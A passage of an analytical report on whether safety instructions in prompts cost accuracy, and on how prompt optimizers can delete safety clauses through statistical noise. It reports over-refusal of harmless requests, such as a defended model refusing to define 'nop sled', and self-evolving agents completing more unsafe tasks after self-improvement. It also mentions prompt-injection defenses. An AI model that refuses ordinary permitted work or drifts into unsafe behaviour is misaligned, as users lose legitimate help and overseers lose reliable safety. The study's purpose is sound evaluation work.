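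The author rightly declined to test any hypotheses, citing the large variance and the small number of repetitions. They did note that the shortest prompt had the highest accuracy for both models. But if the prompts had no effect, the same prompt would still come first for both models one time in eight.

A token limit may also have favored the short prompt. One of the models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, often ran out of tokens before it gave an answer, and in one case it stopped just before naming the correct option. The short prompt includes an instruction to be concise, which may have raised the score by letting more answers finish. The rules also include a request for brevity, but only near the end of a much longer list, and the principles don't include one.

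Because the design includes every combination of prompts, the author could have gotten a more precise result by comparing the four conditions that contain a given prompt with the four that don't. Each side would have had 1,200 answers, which would have lowered the minimum detectable effect to about 6 points.

### An 8-point rise in refusals

In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) developed a way to strengthen or weaken the effect of a safety instruction inside a model. They started with a single sentence that describes the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, and tells it to "strictly refuse" requests for dangerous, toxic or unethical content. Adding this sentence raised the small model Gemma 3 1B's refusal rate on a set of harmless requests from 11.59% to 19.59%. It also cut the success rate of harmful requests from 26.53% to 13.81%.

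The 19.59% comes from 100 requests with ten replies to each. Each reply's label is the majority of five classifications by a second model. The 95% interval is 18.2% to 21.0%, but Dherin and colleagues explain that it covers only the variation between replies to the same requests. They give no interval for the figure without the instruction.

The choice of requests affects refusal rates much more. When they randomly divided their pool of 300 requests into three sets of 100, refusal rates under the same prompt differed by up to 8.0 points between sets, which is as large as the instruction's effect. They then balanced the sets by subject and difficulty. They also tested the same 100 requests with and without the instruction, and this pairing removes most of the variation too.

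If the instruction only ever turned answers into refusals, *v* is 0.08 − 0.0064, or 0.074. The standard error is then 2.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 13 points. The rise would lose significance only if more than about 17 requests in 100 changed outcome. The instruction would then have to make the model *answer* about 5 of the 12 requests that it refuses without the instruction. That is unlikely for a sentence that demands strict refusal, so the rise is very probably real for this exact text.

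Another instruction, to analyze the user's intent and decline harmful requests, had a similar effect. It raised refusals from 18.8% to 24.8% on a different set of 100 requests. Neither comparison included a placebo.

The paper's figures for the larger Gemma 3 4B without the instruction, 26.53% and 11.59%, look like a copying error because they match the smaller model's results to the second decimal. They are not a reliable basis for calculating the instruction's cost for the larger model.

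The 8-point increase in refusals also shouldn't be applied to ordinary use, because the requests are deliberately borderline. One asks for a program that encrypts a user's file system, and its harmful counterpart asks for ransomware. Another asks for an email that prompts someone for their login details, a request some people would want a model to refuse. If one in 100 ordinary requests were this borderline and the instruction didn't affect the rest, it would raise the overall refusal rate by only 0.08 points.

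### Why refusals are easier to detect than lost accuracy

A safety instruction mostly adds refusals, so few changes cancel out. If every change is a new refusal, the disagreement rate (the share of items whose result changes) equals the rise in the refusal rate, and about 90 requests are enough to detect a rise of 8 points. Answers change both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, partly because of run noise. Detecting a 3-point loss in accuracy takes about 1,100 questions at a disagreement rate of 13%, but only about 250 if the instruction never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

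Refusal tests also use deliberately borderline requests, where a small shift in the model's caution changes many replies. This fits Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that system prompts mostly change how readily a model refuses.

In *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, Mai, Hong and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy on 570 MMLU questions and false refusals on 500 requests that sound harmful, using the same seven models for both. Half of the requests were labeled harmless and half controversial. One of the defenses they tested is a "self-reminder", a text added to the user's request that reminds the model to behave responsibly.

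| Model | Accuracy without → with reminder | False refusals without → with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 54% → 52% | 5% → 10% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 18% → 16% | 7% → 22% |
| Vicuna 7B | 48% → 48% | 11% → 38% |
| Llama 2 7B | 31% → 30% | 46% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% → 64% | 19% → 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% → 66% | 8% → 38% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77% → 82% | 9% → 22% |

Refusals rose for every model. Even the smallest rise, 5 points, is three standard errors without adjusting for pairing. Some of the increase may come from how replies were scored, since a reply that apologized and then helped still counted as a refusal.

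Accuracy fell by an average of 0.1 points across the seven models, all of which are now old. If the models' errors are independent, the 95% interval for the average change runs from a 1.3-point gain to a 1.6-point drop. The true interval is probably somewhat wider because the models answered the same questions. Still, this is good evidence that the reminder did little harm to these models' accuracy on general knowledge, even though the marking program counted badly formatted answers as wrong.

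A small average drop in accuracy can hide a large drop in one subject. Mai and colleagues show a Llama model with a jailbreak defense refusing to say what a "nop sled" is, a standard term in computer security. Their benchmark has ten questions from each of 57 subjects. If a clause changed five of the ten computer security answers from right to wrong, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.9 points.

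GPT-4's gain of 5 points is about three standard errors. It remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for seven models, but not after one for every combination of model and defense in the study. The safety content may have contributed little to the gain. Adding an example of the model refusing a harmful request also raised GPT-4's accuracy to 82%, and an automatically tuned prefix raised it to 80%. Mai and colleagues found that these defenses made GPT-4's reasoning 34% longer on average, and suggest that this may explain the gain. A placebo that made the model reason for longer could test that.

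The same two additions also caused the largest losses. The refusal example cut Llama 2's accuracy from 31% to 3%, and the tuned prefix cut it to 2%. Drops that large can't be noise, but a faulty prompt might have caused them. Mai and colleagues found that Llama 2, when given the refusal example, was refusing the harmful request in it instead of answering the user.

### Security reminders in programming tasks

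Programming benchmarks provide the most recent accuracy figures. In BaxBench, models write 28 server applications in each of 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. The benchmark tests whether each program works and then attacks it. The published results cover prompts with no security reminder, a generic reminder to follow best practices, and an "oracle" reminder that names the weaknesses the tests look for. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) lists the results for Claude Opus 4.5. The counts below are calculated from the percentages.

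| Reminder | Programs that work | Programs that work and resist attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% (338) | 56.1% (220) |
| Generic | 84.7% (332) | 66.1% (259) |
| Oracle | 80.9% (317) | 68.6% (269) |

Wang's rule gives a standard error of 1.8 points for a difference in the share of working programs. The generic reminder reduced that share by 1.5 points, with an interval from about −2 to +5, so the true reduction could be zero or serious. The oracle reminder reduced it by 5.4 points, which is three standard errors. However, the 392 tasks come from only 28 scenarios, and a reminder that breaks an application in one framework may well break it in others. An intraclass correlation of 0.10 within scenarios would make the 5.4-point reduction nonsignificant.

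With the generic reminder, 6 fewer programs worked, but 39 more both worked and resisted attack. A developer who counted only working programs might therefore delete the reminder.

Farinha retested the oracle reminder on the 28 scenarios, with uneven results. With Claude Opus 4.5 and one framework, the number of working programs rose from 26 to 27. With a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7, it fell from 23 to 22 in that framework and from 24 to 18 in another. At a disagreement rate of 13%, a test with 28 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 19 percentage points or more, so these runs can neither confirm nor contradict the published drop.

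Farinha's main experiment used a much longer intervention, a set of security requirements that the agent retrieved from a manual. On 59 Python tasks from another benchmark, DualGauge, the number that passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20. Nine tasks got worse and four got better. With 13 disagreements, as in the invented example, the exact test gives *p* = 0.27. The minimum detectable effect is about 17 points. The benefit was easy to detect on the same 59 tasks, where the number that passed every security test rose from 26 to 46.

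A benchmark's scoring method can also exaggerate a loss. The share of DualGauge tasks passing all functional tests fell by 8.5 points, but the share of individual tests passed fell by only 1.3 points. In a BaxBench run with the same requirements, six programs failed after working without the requirements. Farinha attributes four of these failures to code that was stricter than the tests expected. For example, one program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1". The other two failures were plain coding errors. The password example is hard to dispute, but Farinha wrote the manual and classified the failures alone, so an independent check would be useful.

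*RealSec-bench* (2026) reports a larger drop. With security guidelines, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of functionally correct code fell from 16.19% to 9.52% (from 17 to 10 of 105 tasks), which the researchers read as a possible trade-off. If seven tasks got worse and none got better, the exact test gives *p* = 0.016. The *p*-value rises to 0.04 if eight got worse and one got better, and to 0.07 if nine got worse and two got better. The result is therefore significant only if at most one task improved. It is also one of the more striking results among several models, which makes a chance finding more likely.

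The gains in *RealSec-bench* are weaker still. The researchers conclude that the guidelines helped DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 write secure code without harming correctness. The number of programs that were both correct and secure rose from 5 to 9 for one model and from 7 to 10 for the other. Neither gain could be statistically significant, even if no task got worse.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) is the clearest report of no cost. The researchers appended one sentence about security to 450 tasks. For three of four models, the rate of secure solutions rose by 15 to 21 points while the functional pass rate "barely moves". With 450 tasks, the minimum detectable effect is about 5 to 7 points, depending on the pass rate. The result isn't a clean test of a security clause, because the added sentence also asks the model to satisfy the functional requirements, which could have offset a loss caused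 by the security request.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) has a better design for isolating the effect of a prompt's content. It adds more specific guidance to a generic security reminder, so comparing the versions shows what the guidance adds to a prompt that already mentions security. The longer versions would still need a placebo to control for their length. The researchers kept their prompts simple partly because they thought optimizing them for security might further reduce functional performance.

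### Small tests and unsuitable comparisons

Two other studies tested safety prompts on small sets of harmless tasks. One is *LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, which includes 56 harmless cases and 20 more tasks from another benchmark. Some models did moderately worse with the safety prompt, but not all did. A set of 56 cases is only large enough to reliably detect differences of about 13 to 19 points or more, so much of the variation between models could be noise.

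*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that a prompt asking models to consider potential harm made all three tested models safer, but its effect on refusals of 100 harmless but sensitive queries varied. The paper tested these queries at three context lengths. The results can't be treated as coming from 300 independent queries, because the same 100 were repeated at each length.

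Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense*, measured a real and often overlooked side effect of defenses that change the model or add specially trained tokens, rather than of a clause in the prompt. With one of these defenses, SecAlign, the share of planted instructions that Llama 3.3 70B did not obey rose from 47.8% to 99.3%, but the share of cases where the model kept text that the task needed fell from 96.5% to 71.0%. In a translation task, for instance, a defended model may silently drop a sentence that looks like a command. Someone testing a clause such as "ignore instructions in documents" should check for the same failure, which is easy to miss because the rest of the translation can still read well.

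### Which costs exceed the noise

None of the studies in the table used a placebo. Each compared a prompt containing its safety text with one that lacked it. Except in the course experiment, each result below concerns only one version of the safety text. Only Farinha reports how many tasks changed in each direction. Changes and detectable effects are in percentage points, and the calculations assume one run where the table doesn't give the number of runs.

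| Study and outcome | Questions | Change with safety text | Detectable effect | Larger than the noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard course experiment: accuracy | 100, redrawn 3 times | No test made | 11 | Undetermined |
| Dherin and colleagues: refusals | 100, up to 10 runs | +8.0 | 8 to 10 | Very probably |
| Mai and colleagues: refusals | 500 | +5 to +57 | 3 to 6 | Yes, for all seven models |
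| Mai and colleagues: accuracy, seven-model average | 570 | −0.1 | 2 | No, and a large average cost is unlikely |
| Mai and colleagues: accuracy, GPT-4 | 570 | +5 | 5 | Probably, as a gain |
| BaxBench, generic reminder: working programs | 392 | −1.5 | 5 | Undetermined |
| BaxBench, oracle reminder: working programs | 392 | −5.4 | 5 | Probably, unless results cluster by scenario |
| Farinha, DualGauge: working programs | 59, 1 run | −8.5 | 17 | Undetermined |
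| *RealSec-bench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet: correct code | 105 | −6.7 | 9 | Undetermined |
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark*: working programs | 450 | Close to 0 | 5 to 7 | No, but a few points remain possible |
| *LPS-Bench*: harmless tasks completed | 56 | Varies by model | 13 to 19 | Undetermined |
| *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*: refusals | 100, at 3 lengths | Varies by model | 8 to 14 | Undetermined |

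These verdicts apply to the exact prompts tested. Judging the effect of the clause's content also requires accounting for wording noise. If τ is 1.5 points, testing one wording per arm contributes a standard error of 2.1 points. Combined in quadrature, this raises the standard error for BaxBench's oracle reminder from 1.8 to 2.8 points, and the 5.4-point drop is no longer significant, even if there is no clustering by scenario. GPT-4's gain loses significance for the same reason.

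The rise in refusals is better supported, because different safety texts produced it in different models. The lack of placebo prompts also matters less for this result, because a neutral sentence about office hours is unlikely to make Llama 3 refuse four times as often.

### Why "no significant drop" is weak evidence

Suppose a clause lowers the true completion rate by 3 points, and ten teams each test it on 56 tasks with a disagreement rate of 13%. Each team has about a 10% chance of finding a significant drop, so on average nine of the ten will report none. A reviewer who counted the results would conclude that the clause doesn't lower completion. Pooling the results would be better, but a test on all 560 tasks would still miss the drop about half the time.

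A reader should therefore ask for the largest cost consistent with the data. Even if *Last Secure Code Benchmark* had measured no change for one model, a disagreement rate of 13% would leave an interval of about 3.3 points on either side of zero. That would rule out a 10-point cost but not the 3-point cost that worries the developer.

Farinha properly fixed a margin of 5 points in advance and reported that the DualGauge result missed it, but the study was too small for that margin. With 59 tasks and 22% disagreement, it could have ruled out a 5-point drop in the pass rate only if the security requirements had raised the rate by more than 5 points.

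## How optimizers mistake noise for a gain from deleting a clause

So far the developer has chosen which clause to test and judged the result herself. She could instead use a prompt optimizer. One run can include dozens of comparisons like her 81 against 84, and the optimizer usually acts on each one without checking whether the gap is larger than the noise.

### Propose, score, keep if better

The basic loop has three steps:

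1. **Propose.** A language model reads the current prompt, usually along with some tasks that went wrong, and writes one or more changed versions.
2. **Score.** The optimizer runs each version on a selection set, the tasks whose scores decide which changes it keeps.
3. **Keep if better.** If the best new version scores higher than the current prompt, it becomes the current prompt. Then the loop starts again.

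Real optimizers vary these steps. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) describes two such optimizers. One of them, SkillOpt, improves a document of instructions that goes before each task. At each step, a second model suggests a few additions, deletions and replacements based on successes and failures. SkillOpt keeps the edited document only if it beats the best selection score so far, and it stores rejected edits to make the model less likely to suggest them again.

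GEPA keeps a pool of prompts. It picks one that does best on at least some of the selection tasks and tries it on a few training tasks. A model then reads the full record of those attempts and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same training tasks, GEPA scores it on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest selection score.

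A third optimizer, MIPROv2, writes a fixed set of candidate instructions at the start, then uses the scores so far to choose which one to try next (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*).

Of the three optimizers, only SkillOpt treats deletion as a separate kind of edit, but a rewrite by GEPA or MIPROv2 can also leave out a clause. Rewrites and bundled edits can remove a clause even without noise. If a new version adds a useful format rule and drops a safety clause, the real gain from the format rule can offset any loss from the deletion, so the optimizer keeps the new version.

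### Deleting a clause that costs nothing

Suppose none of the developer's three safety clauses affects accuracy on harmless tasks. An optimizer deletes one of them and reruns her 100 questions. As before, about 13 answers change between right and wrong, and each is equally likely to change in either direction. The score therefore rises about half the time.

The exact figure depends on ties, which occur in about 11% of such trials. An optimizer that requires a strictly higher score deletes the harmless clause 44% of the time, and one that also accepts ties deletes it 56% of the time. When the score rises, the average gain is about 3 points, so the gap that made the developer suspicious is typical of deleting a clause that has no effect on accuracy.

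If three clauses have no effect on accuracy and each is tested in an independent trial, deleting at least one of them will appear to improve accuracy with probability 1 − (1/2)³, or seven times in eight. The trials would be independent if each used its own questions, but most optimizers compare every deletion with the same score for the full prompt. If that score is low by chance, all three deletions look good. The four prompts are equally accurate, so if their errors are of similar size, each has about a one in four chance of scoring highest. At least one deletion therefore outscores the full prompt about three times in four. If the prompt has ten clauses with no effect and the optimizer tries deleting each one, this happens about ten times in eleven.

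Whether a clause really hurts performance has surprisingly little effect on how likely the optimizer is to delete it. The table gives the chance that the optimizer deletes a clause in one trial, counting half of the ties as deletions.

| True effect of the clause on accuracy | 100 questions | 1,100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1 point | 39% | 18% |
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Lowers it by 1 point | 61% | 82% |
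| Lowers it by 3 points | 80% | Nearly 100% |

With 100 questions, an optimizer has about a 0.6 chance of deleting a clause that truly lowers the score by one point, compared with 0.5 for a clause that has no effect, so a deletion is very weak evidence that the clause lowered the score. Using more questions makes real losses easier to recognize and shrinks the false gain that the optimizer reports. But the optimizer will still delete a clause with no effect half the time, because it accepts any gain above zero, and half of all chance differences are above zero however small they are.

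### Why deletions can accumulate

The argument in this part follows from the rules of the loop and uses invented rates. No experiment has measured these rates for safety clauses.

The selection score covers only harmless tasks, so it doesn't measure the clause's effect on safety. It therefore ranks a clause that prevents serious accidents no higher than one that does nothing, if neither affects performance on those tasks, and the optimizer can delete either one.

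If each trial uses new questions, a harmless clause has a 1/2 chance of surviving one trial, a 1/4 chance of surviving two and a 1/32 chance of surviving five. The chance that all three safety clauses survive two trials each is 1/64.

Deletions matter more because clauses are harder to restore than to delete. A deleted clause returns only if something proposes it again. Optimizers base their proposals mainly on failed tasks, and a missing safety clause doesn't cause failures on harmless tasks, so nothing in the failures would lead a model to suggest restoring it.

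Suppose the loop proposes deleting a clause once in 10 rounds and restoring it once in 200 rounds, and accepts either proposal half the time. The clause then has about a 37% chance of being in the prompt after 20 rounds. In the long run, it is present about 5% of the time (1/21), which is the restoration rate divided by the sum of the two rates. The acceptance chance cancels out of this ratio, so the clause is usually absent because the loop proposes deleting it more often than restoring it.

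These numbers would change with the details of each optimizer. SkillOpt keeps a record of rejected edits, so it is less likely to try deleting a clause again after rejecting the deletion once. GEPA keeps older prompts in its pool, so a later rewrite can start from a version that still has the clause.

### The best of several candidates

Optimizers often score several candidates and keep the one with the highest score, which adds another source of error. The winner's score usually reflects some luck as well as quality, because its questions happened to suit it. The score is therefore too high on average, an effect known as the winner's curse.

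Hu and Tang model a round in which the optimizer scores *K* candidates against the current prompt on the same questions. For each candidate,

measured gain = true gain + shared error + candidate-specific error.

The shared error comes mostly from the current prompt's score. If that prompt scored low by chance on these questions, every candidate's gain is too high by the same amount. This can cause the optimizer to accept a change when it should accept none, but only the candidate-specific error can change which candidate ranks first. In most of Hu and Tang's test runs, each of the two errors made up roughly half of the error variance.

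Let *s* be the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains and *e* the standard deviation of the candidate-specific error. If both are normally distributed and the questions are new, the expected overstatement of the best candidate's gain is

κ × *e*²/√(*s*² + *e*²),

where κ is the average highest value among *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.85 for three candidates, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. More candidates increase the overstatement and more questions reduce it, because *e* is proportional to 1/√*n*.

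The formula also implies that the curse is worse when candidates are nearly equal in quality, since the winner is then a matter of luck. Candidates that each delete one clause of ten are likely to be nearly equal. In the table, the standard deviation of the true effects is 1 point for ten deletions and 7 points for ten complete rewrites, the latter being typical of several of Hu and Tang's settings. Both columns assume 13% disagreement with the current prompt and an equal split between the two kinds of error.

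| Selection questions | Overstatement, best of ten deletions | Overstatement, best of ten rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.7 points | 6.6 points |
| 100 | 3.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 0.1 points |

With 100 questions, the best deletion would appear to beat the average deletion by 4.2 points, but only 0.6 of those points would be real.

These figures describe the best candidate whether or not the optimizer accepts it. When most changes are harmful, the bias is larger among accepted changes, because the optimizer accepts a harmful change only if noise makes it look helpful. Suppose a clause improves accuracy by 3.6 points, which equals the standard error on 100 questions. The optimizer would delete it in about 16% of trials, and in those trials the measured gain from deleting it would be too high by 5.5 points on average.

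Hu and Tang checked the model against 72 changes that loops accepted in their first round, before they reused any questions. With 16 selection questions, the measured gains overstated the true gains by 9.1 points on average, and the model predicted 9.0. With 64 questions the figures were 3.2 and 3.8, and with 256 they were 0.1 and 1.3. The model gives a fair idea of the typical overstatement, but it can't correct an individual result because it was several points off for some combinations of language model and task.

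### How much real loops overstate their gains

In Hu and Tang's main experiment, small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four candidates per round. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Hu and Tang fixed the design in advance, ran each of four model-task combinations eight times, and scored the final instructions on 600 questions not used in selection.

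The final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. On Banking77, loops with 16 questions had an apparent gain of 12.5 points, but their held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

A loop can improve a prompt even when its score is inflated. On TREC, held-out accuracy rose by 14 points with 16 questions, and by 20 to 24 with 256. These loops started from a single sentence ("Classify the question."), which left plenty of room for improvement.

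After the first rewrite, most proposals did harm. In runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out questions, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. Using a larger model to write the proposals made little difference. Good changes therefore run out quickly, and the optimizer is then mostly choosing between harmful and neutral ones.

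A developer with a finished system prompt starts in that second phase. Hu and Tang tested this case by giving loops a competent starting instruction, and by restarting GEPA from the best prompt it had found. The table shows the average reported gain, then the average held-out gain, in points.

| Loop and task | 16 selection questions | 256 selection questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better, TREC | +12.5 reported, −2.2 real | +5.4 reported, +4.3 real |
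| Keep-if-better, Banking77 | +14.1 reported, 0.0 real | +3.3 reported, +1.8 real |
| GEPA, TREC | +25.0 reported, +1.6 real | +3.0 reported, +0.8 real |
| GEPA, Banking77 | +25.0 reported, +4.1 real | +3.7 reported, +1.9 real |

With a one-sentence starting prompt and 16 selection questions, GEPA's reported gain on Banking77 was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. On TREC, the reported gain was 38.8 points and the real gain was 19.2. MIPROv2 overstated its gain by less. Its selection scores on Banking77 implied a gain of about 5 points, but the prompts it returned scored 1.6 points lower than the starting prompt.

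These findings concern the selection score, which appears in an optimizer's log and which someone would cite to justify deleting a clause. They don't undermine the gains published in the GEPA paper, because that paper reports results on separate test sets.

A larger selection set made the reported gains more accurate but didn't always produce better prompts. On the same budget of 1,000 scored tasks, GEPA could find only three candidates with 256 selection questions, and its held-out gain was no larger than with 16 questions. All of these experiments used small or mid-sized open models and short tasks with clear answers. Multi-step agent tasks would add noise between runs, which would probably increase the winner's curse.

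### Reused questions and lock-in

Most optimizers reuse the same selection set in every round. That can make a loop more cautious about later changes, including deletions.

Suppose the optimizer deletes a harmless clause and the score rises from 81 to 84 by luck. The next candidate has to beat 84, although the new prompt's true accuracy is no higher than the old one's. A candidate without the same luck starts 3 points behind. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in.

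*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) works out an extreme case. A loop scores a series of proposals on the same questions. Every proposal is exactly as good as the starting prompt, and each score has an independent error. The first proposal beats the starting prompt with probability 1/2. The second must score highest of three prompts, which has probability 1/3, and the third must score highest of four, which has probability 1/4. On average, the loop accepts 2.9 of the first 25 proposals and only 6.5 of the first 1,000. If the loop used new questions for each proposal, it would accept about half of them.

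Real prompts fall between these cases. A version with one more clause deleted gives mostly the same answers as its parent, so it keeps much of the parent's luck. The next deletion may then have close to an even chance again.

Hu and Tang's data are consistent with some lock-in. With 16 selection questions, the changes that loops accepted after an earlier success overstated their gains by 5.2 points, while the model predicts 9.7 points for new questions. In runs with 256 questions, the share of candidates that scored above the current instruction fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. Most of that fall could simply reflect how rare clear improvements became, since the share of candidates with a held-out gain above 1.8 points also fell, from 32% to 2.3%.

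After an early lucky deletion, this caution may protect the remaining safety clauses, but it also blocks the deleted one from being restored. If removing a clause raised the score from 81 to 84 on these questions, restoring it will lower the score back to 81, provided that the rest of the prompt is the same and the model answers consistently. The loop will reject the restoration every time anyone proposes it. A run on new questions would give the clause an even chance.

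### Which selection gains held up on new questions

Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA and SkillOpt with two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, on MATH-500 and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The selection sets had 50 or 100 questions. For the DeepSeek runs, they also simulated the gain that noise alone would produce if the optimizer picked the highest-scoring of several equally good candidates.

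| Model, optimizer and task | Gain on selection set | Median gain from noise alone | Gain on test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, SkillOpt, MATH-500 | +6.0 | 6.2 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek, GEPA, MATH-500 | +6.0 | 1.9 | +5.6 |
| DeepSeek, SkillOpt, HotpotQA | +0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek, GEPA, HotpotQA | +1.3 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen, SkillOpt, MATH-500 | +6.0 | Not simulated | +3.6 |
| Qwen, GEPA, MATH-500 | +5.1 | Not simulated | +7.6 |
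| Qwen, SkillOpt, HotpotQA | +15.6 | Not simulated | −3.2 |
| Qwen, GEPA, HotpotQA | None (kept the start) | Not simulated | 0.0 |

GEPA's selection gains use a combined score that includes format and reliability, so they aren't on quite the same scale as its test gains.

The first two rows show why the number of candidates matters. Both DeepSeek runs on MATH-500 reported a gain of 6.0 points. SkillOpt tried 20 edited versions on 50 questions, and luck alone would produce a gain that large about half the time. GEPA scored only three new candidates on 100 questions, where luck would produce a gain above 4.9 points only one time in 20. On the test set, SkillOpt's gain almost disappeared, while GEPA's was the only one from the four DeepSeek runs to hold up. GEPA's gain on MATH-500 also held up with Qwen.

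The real gain came from better formatting rather than better mathematics. Giummarra and colleagues examined the 18 test problems that DeepSeek got right only with GEPA's prompt. Without that prompt, the model ran out of space before answering 12 of them, and it answered the other six correctly but in a form that the marking program rejected. A deletion could also produce a real gain by removing text that leads the model to write too much.

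Selection noise alone probably doesn't explain SkillOpt's loss with Qwen on HotpotQA. A gain of 15.6 points on 100 questions is well above what noise produced in the DeepSeek simulation for the same task. The starting score was 62 on the selection questions but 82 on the test questions, which suggests that the two measurements differed in more than the choice of questions. An optimizer can find a change that helps under its own scoring conditions but makes the deployed prompt worse.

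GEPA's measured gains were also too high on a more realistic task. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to improve an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. Judge models scored each report from 0 to 1. GEPA selected prompts on 24 tasks, and the researchers tested the result on 500 tasks about other topics. The score rose by 0.202 on the selection tasks and by 0.079 on the new ones. In two more runs, the score on the new tasks rose by 0.130 and 0.112. The agent therefore did improve, but the gap between its gains on the selection tasks and on the new tasks varied from 0.034 to 0.160.

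Memorization seemed a likely explanation for the gap, since nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of answers to training questions. Lumer and colleagues tested this by scoring the prompt on those same questions. It gained only 0.090, about the same as on new topics, so the memorized answers added almost nothing to its score. The researchers attribute the gap to selecting the prompt on a small sample with a noisy judge.

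The same result shows that selection can keep useless text as well as delete useful text. When the researchers removed the memorized material from the winning prompt, the score on 100 new tasks fell by 0.036, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.096 to a rise of 0.021. They could not tell whether deleting even this large part of the prompt had hurt performance.

Two other studies suggest that small selection sets are weak at identifying real improvements. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared loops that accept every rewrite with loops that use 50 questions to choose among three rewrites. Choosing helped in some setups but made no detectable difference in most. They ran the selective version only five times per setup, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026)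 reports that, for agents that save written lessons from experience, the selection test agreed with later results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time.

### Luck between runs

Each round starts from the result of the last, so a chance decision early in a run can affect everything after it. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied web-browsing agents that write themselves lessons after each task. Across three identical runs per setup, adding this memory of lessons increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. The agents keep new lessons without testing them first, so these results concern accumulated luck rather than the winner's curse.

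Task order mattered too. With tasks in the benchmark's usual order, roughly from easy to hard, one memory method raised the success rate by 1.5 points, which could be chance. When the tasks were shuffled, performance fell by 4.5 points. If task order affects optimizers similarly, two runs that start from the same prompt could easily delete different safety clauses.

Few researchers check for this. Chen and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of systems that their creators describe as recursively self-improving, a group that includes prompt optimizers. Only 22% of the studies evaluated two or more complete runs of the self-improvement loop. About 60% tested the final system on tasks not used for selection, and the figure was 45% in a sample that people coded by hand.

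Noise also affects safety checks, such as a few harmful requests added to the test to catch bad deletions. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on its own answers and used ten prompts to check whether it still refused harmful requests. Refusals seemed to fall by 10 points, but the drop disappeared with 50 prompts. Of three repeats of the larger test, one showed a significant drop of 11.5 points and the others showed drops of 1.5 and 0.5 points.

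Xu and colleagues also found that an unchanged model can appear to change. They gave an untrained model the same 200 mathematics problems twice, at the setting that should make its answers repeatable. On the second run, it solved 6 problems it had missed on the first and missed 9 it had solved. Most such changes came from the way the server processes many requests at once. They studied training, not prompts, but an optimizer that scores each prompt once is exposed to the same noise.

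### Evidence on lost safety text

No published experiment appears to track whether prompt optimizers drop safety clauses, or to distinguish deletions caused by noise from deletions of clauses that actually reduce performance. The claim that noise can lead an optimizer to delete a harmless safety clause is therefore an inference from the arithmetic of the optimization loop and from general evidence that optimizers keep changes that don't help.

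The closest experiments measure whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves on ordinary tasks. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports safety losses from changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow. SEAgent, a computer-using agent, completed 39.5% of unsafe tasks before improving itself and 55.3% afterward. The survey also reports that experience from harmless tasks alone made agents more vulnerable to later attacks.

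*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses the design most relevant to prompts. It keeps the underlying model fixed and changes only a written memory, so any loss of safety has to come from the text. However, the agents add text to that memory and never delete a rule, and the study uses no selection score to decide what stays.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) shows how much a single safety instruction can affect an agent's behavior. In the study, agents collected software from outside sources and turned it into tools for themselves. With no special instruction, an agent running Qwen3-235B refused unsafe software 7% of the time. When told to assess each project and refuse unsafe ones, it refused 69% of the time. The same instruction raised the refusal rate of an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash from 3% to 69%.

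Deletions might be less common than the arithmetic suggests, because optimizers tend to lengthen prompts. GEPA, for example, expanded one of the research agent's two prompts from 679 words to 2,536. A model that proposes rewrites may also recognize a safety rule and leave it alone. But some loops limit the length of a rewrite. Hu and Tang's proposer had to stay under 120 words, which could force it to cut clauses from a longer prompt. Their starting instructions contained no safety text, so their results can't show which clauses would be cut first.

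In a direct test, researchers would first use a large set of questions to measure how much each of several safety clauses lowers performance on harmless tasks. They would then run an optimizer many times on a prompt containing those clauses, record every clause it deleted, and compare the deletion rates for clauses that lower performance and clauses that don't. Adding placebo clauses to the starting prompt would show whether the optimizer removes safety text more often than other text of the same length.

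## Deciding whether to accept a clause deletion

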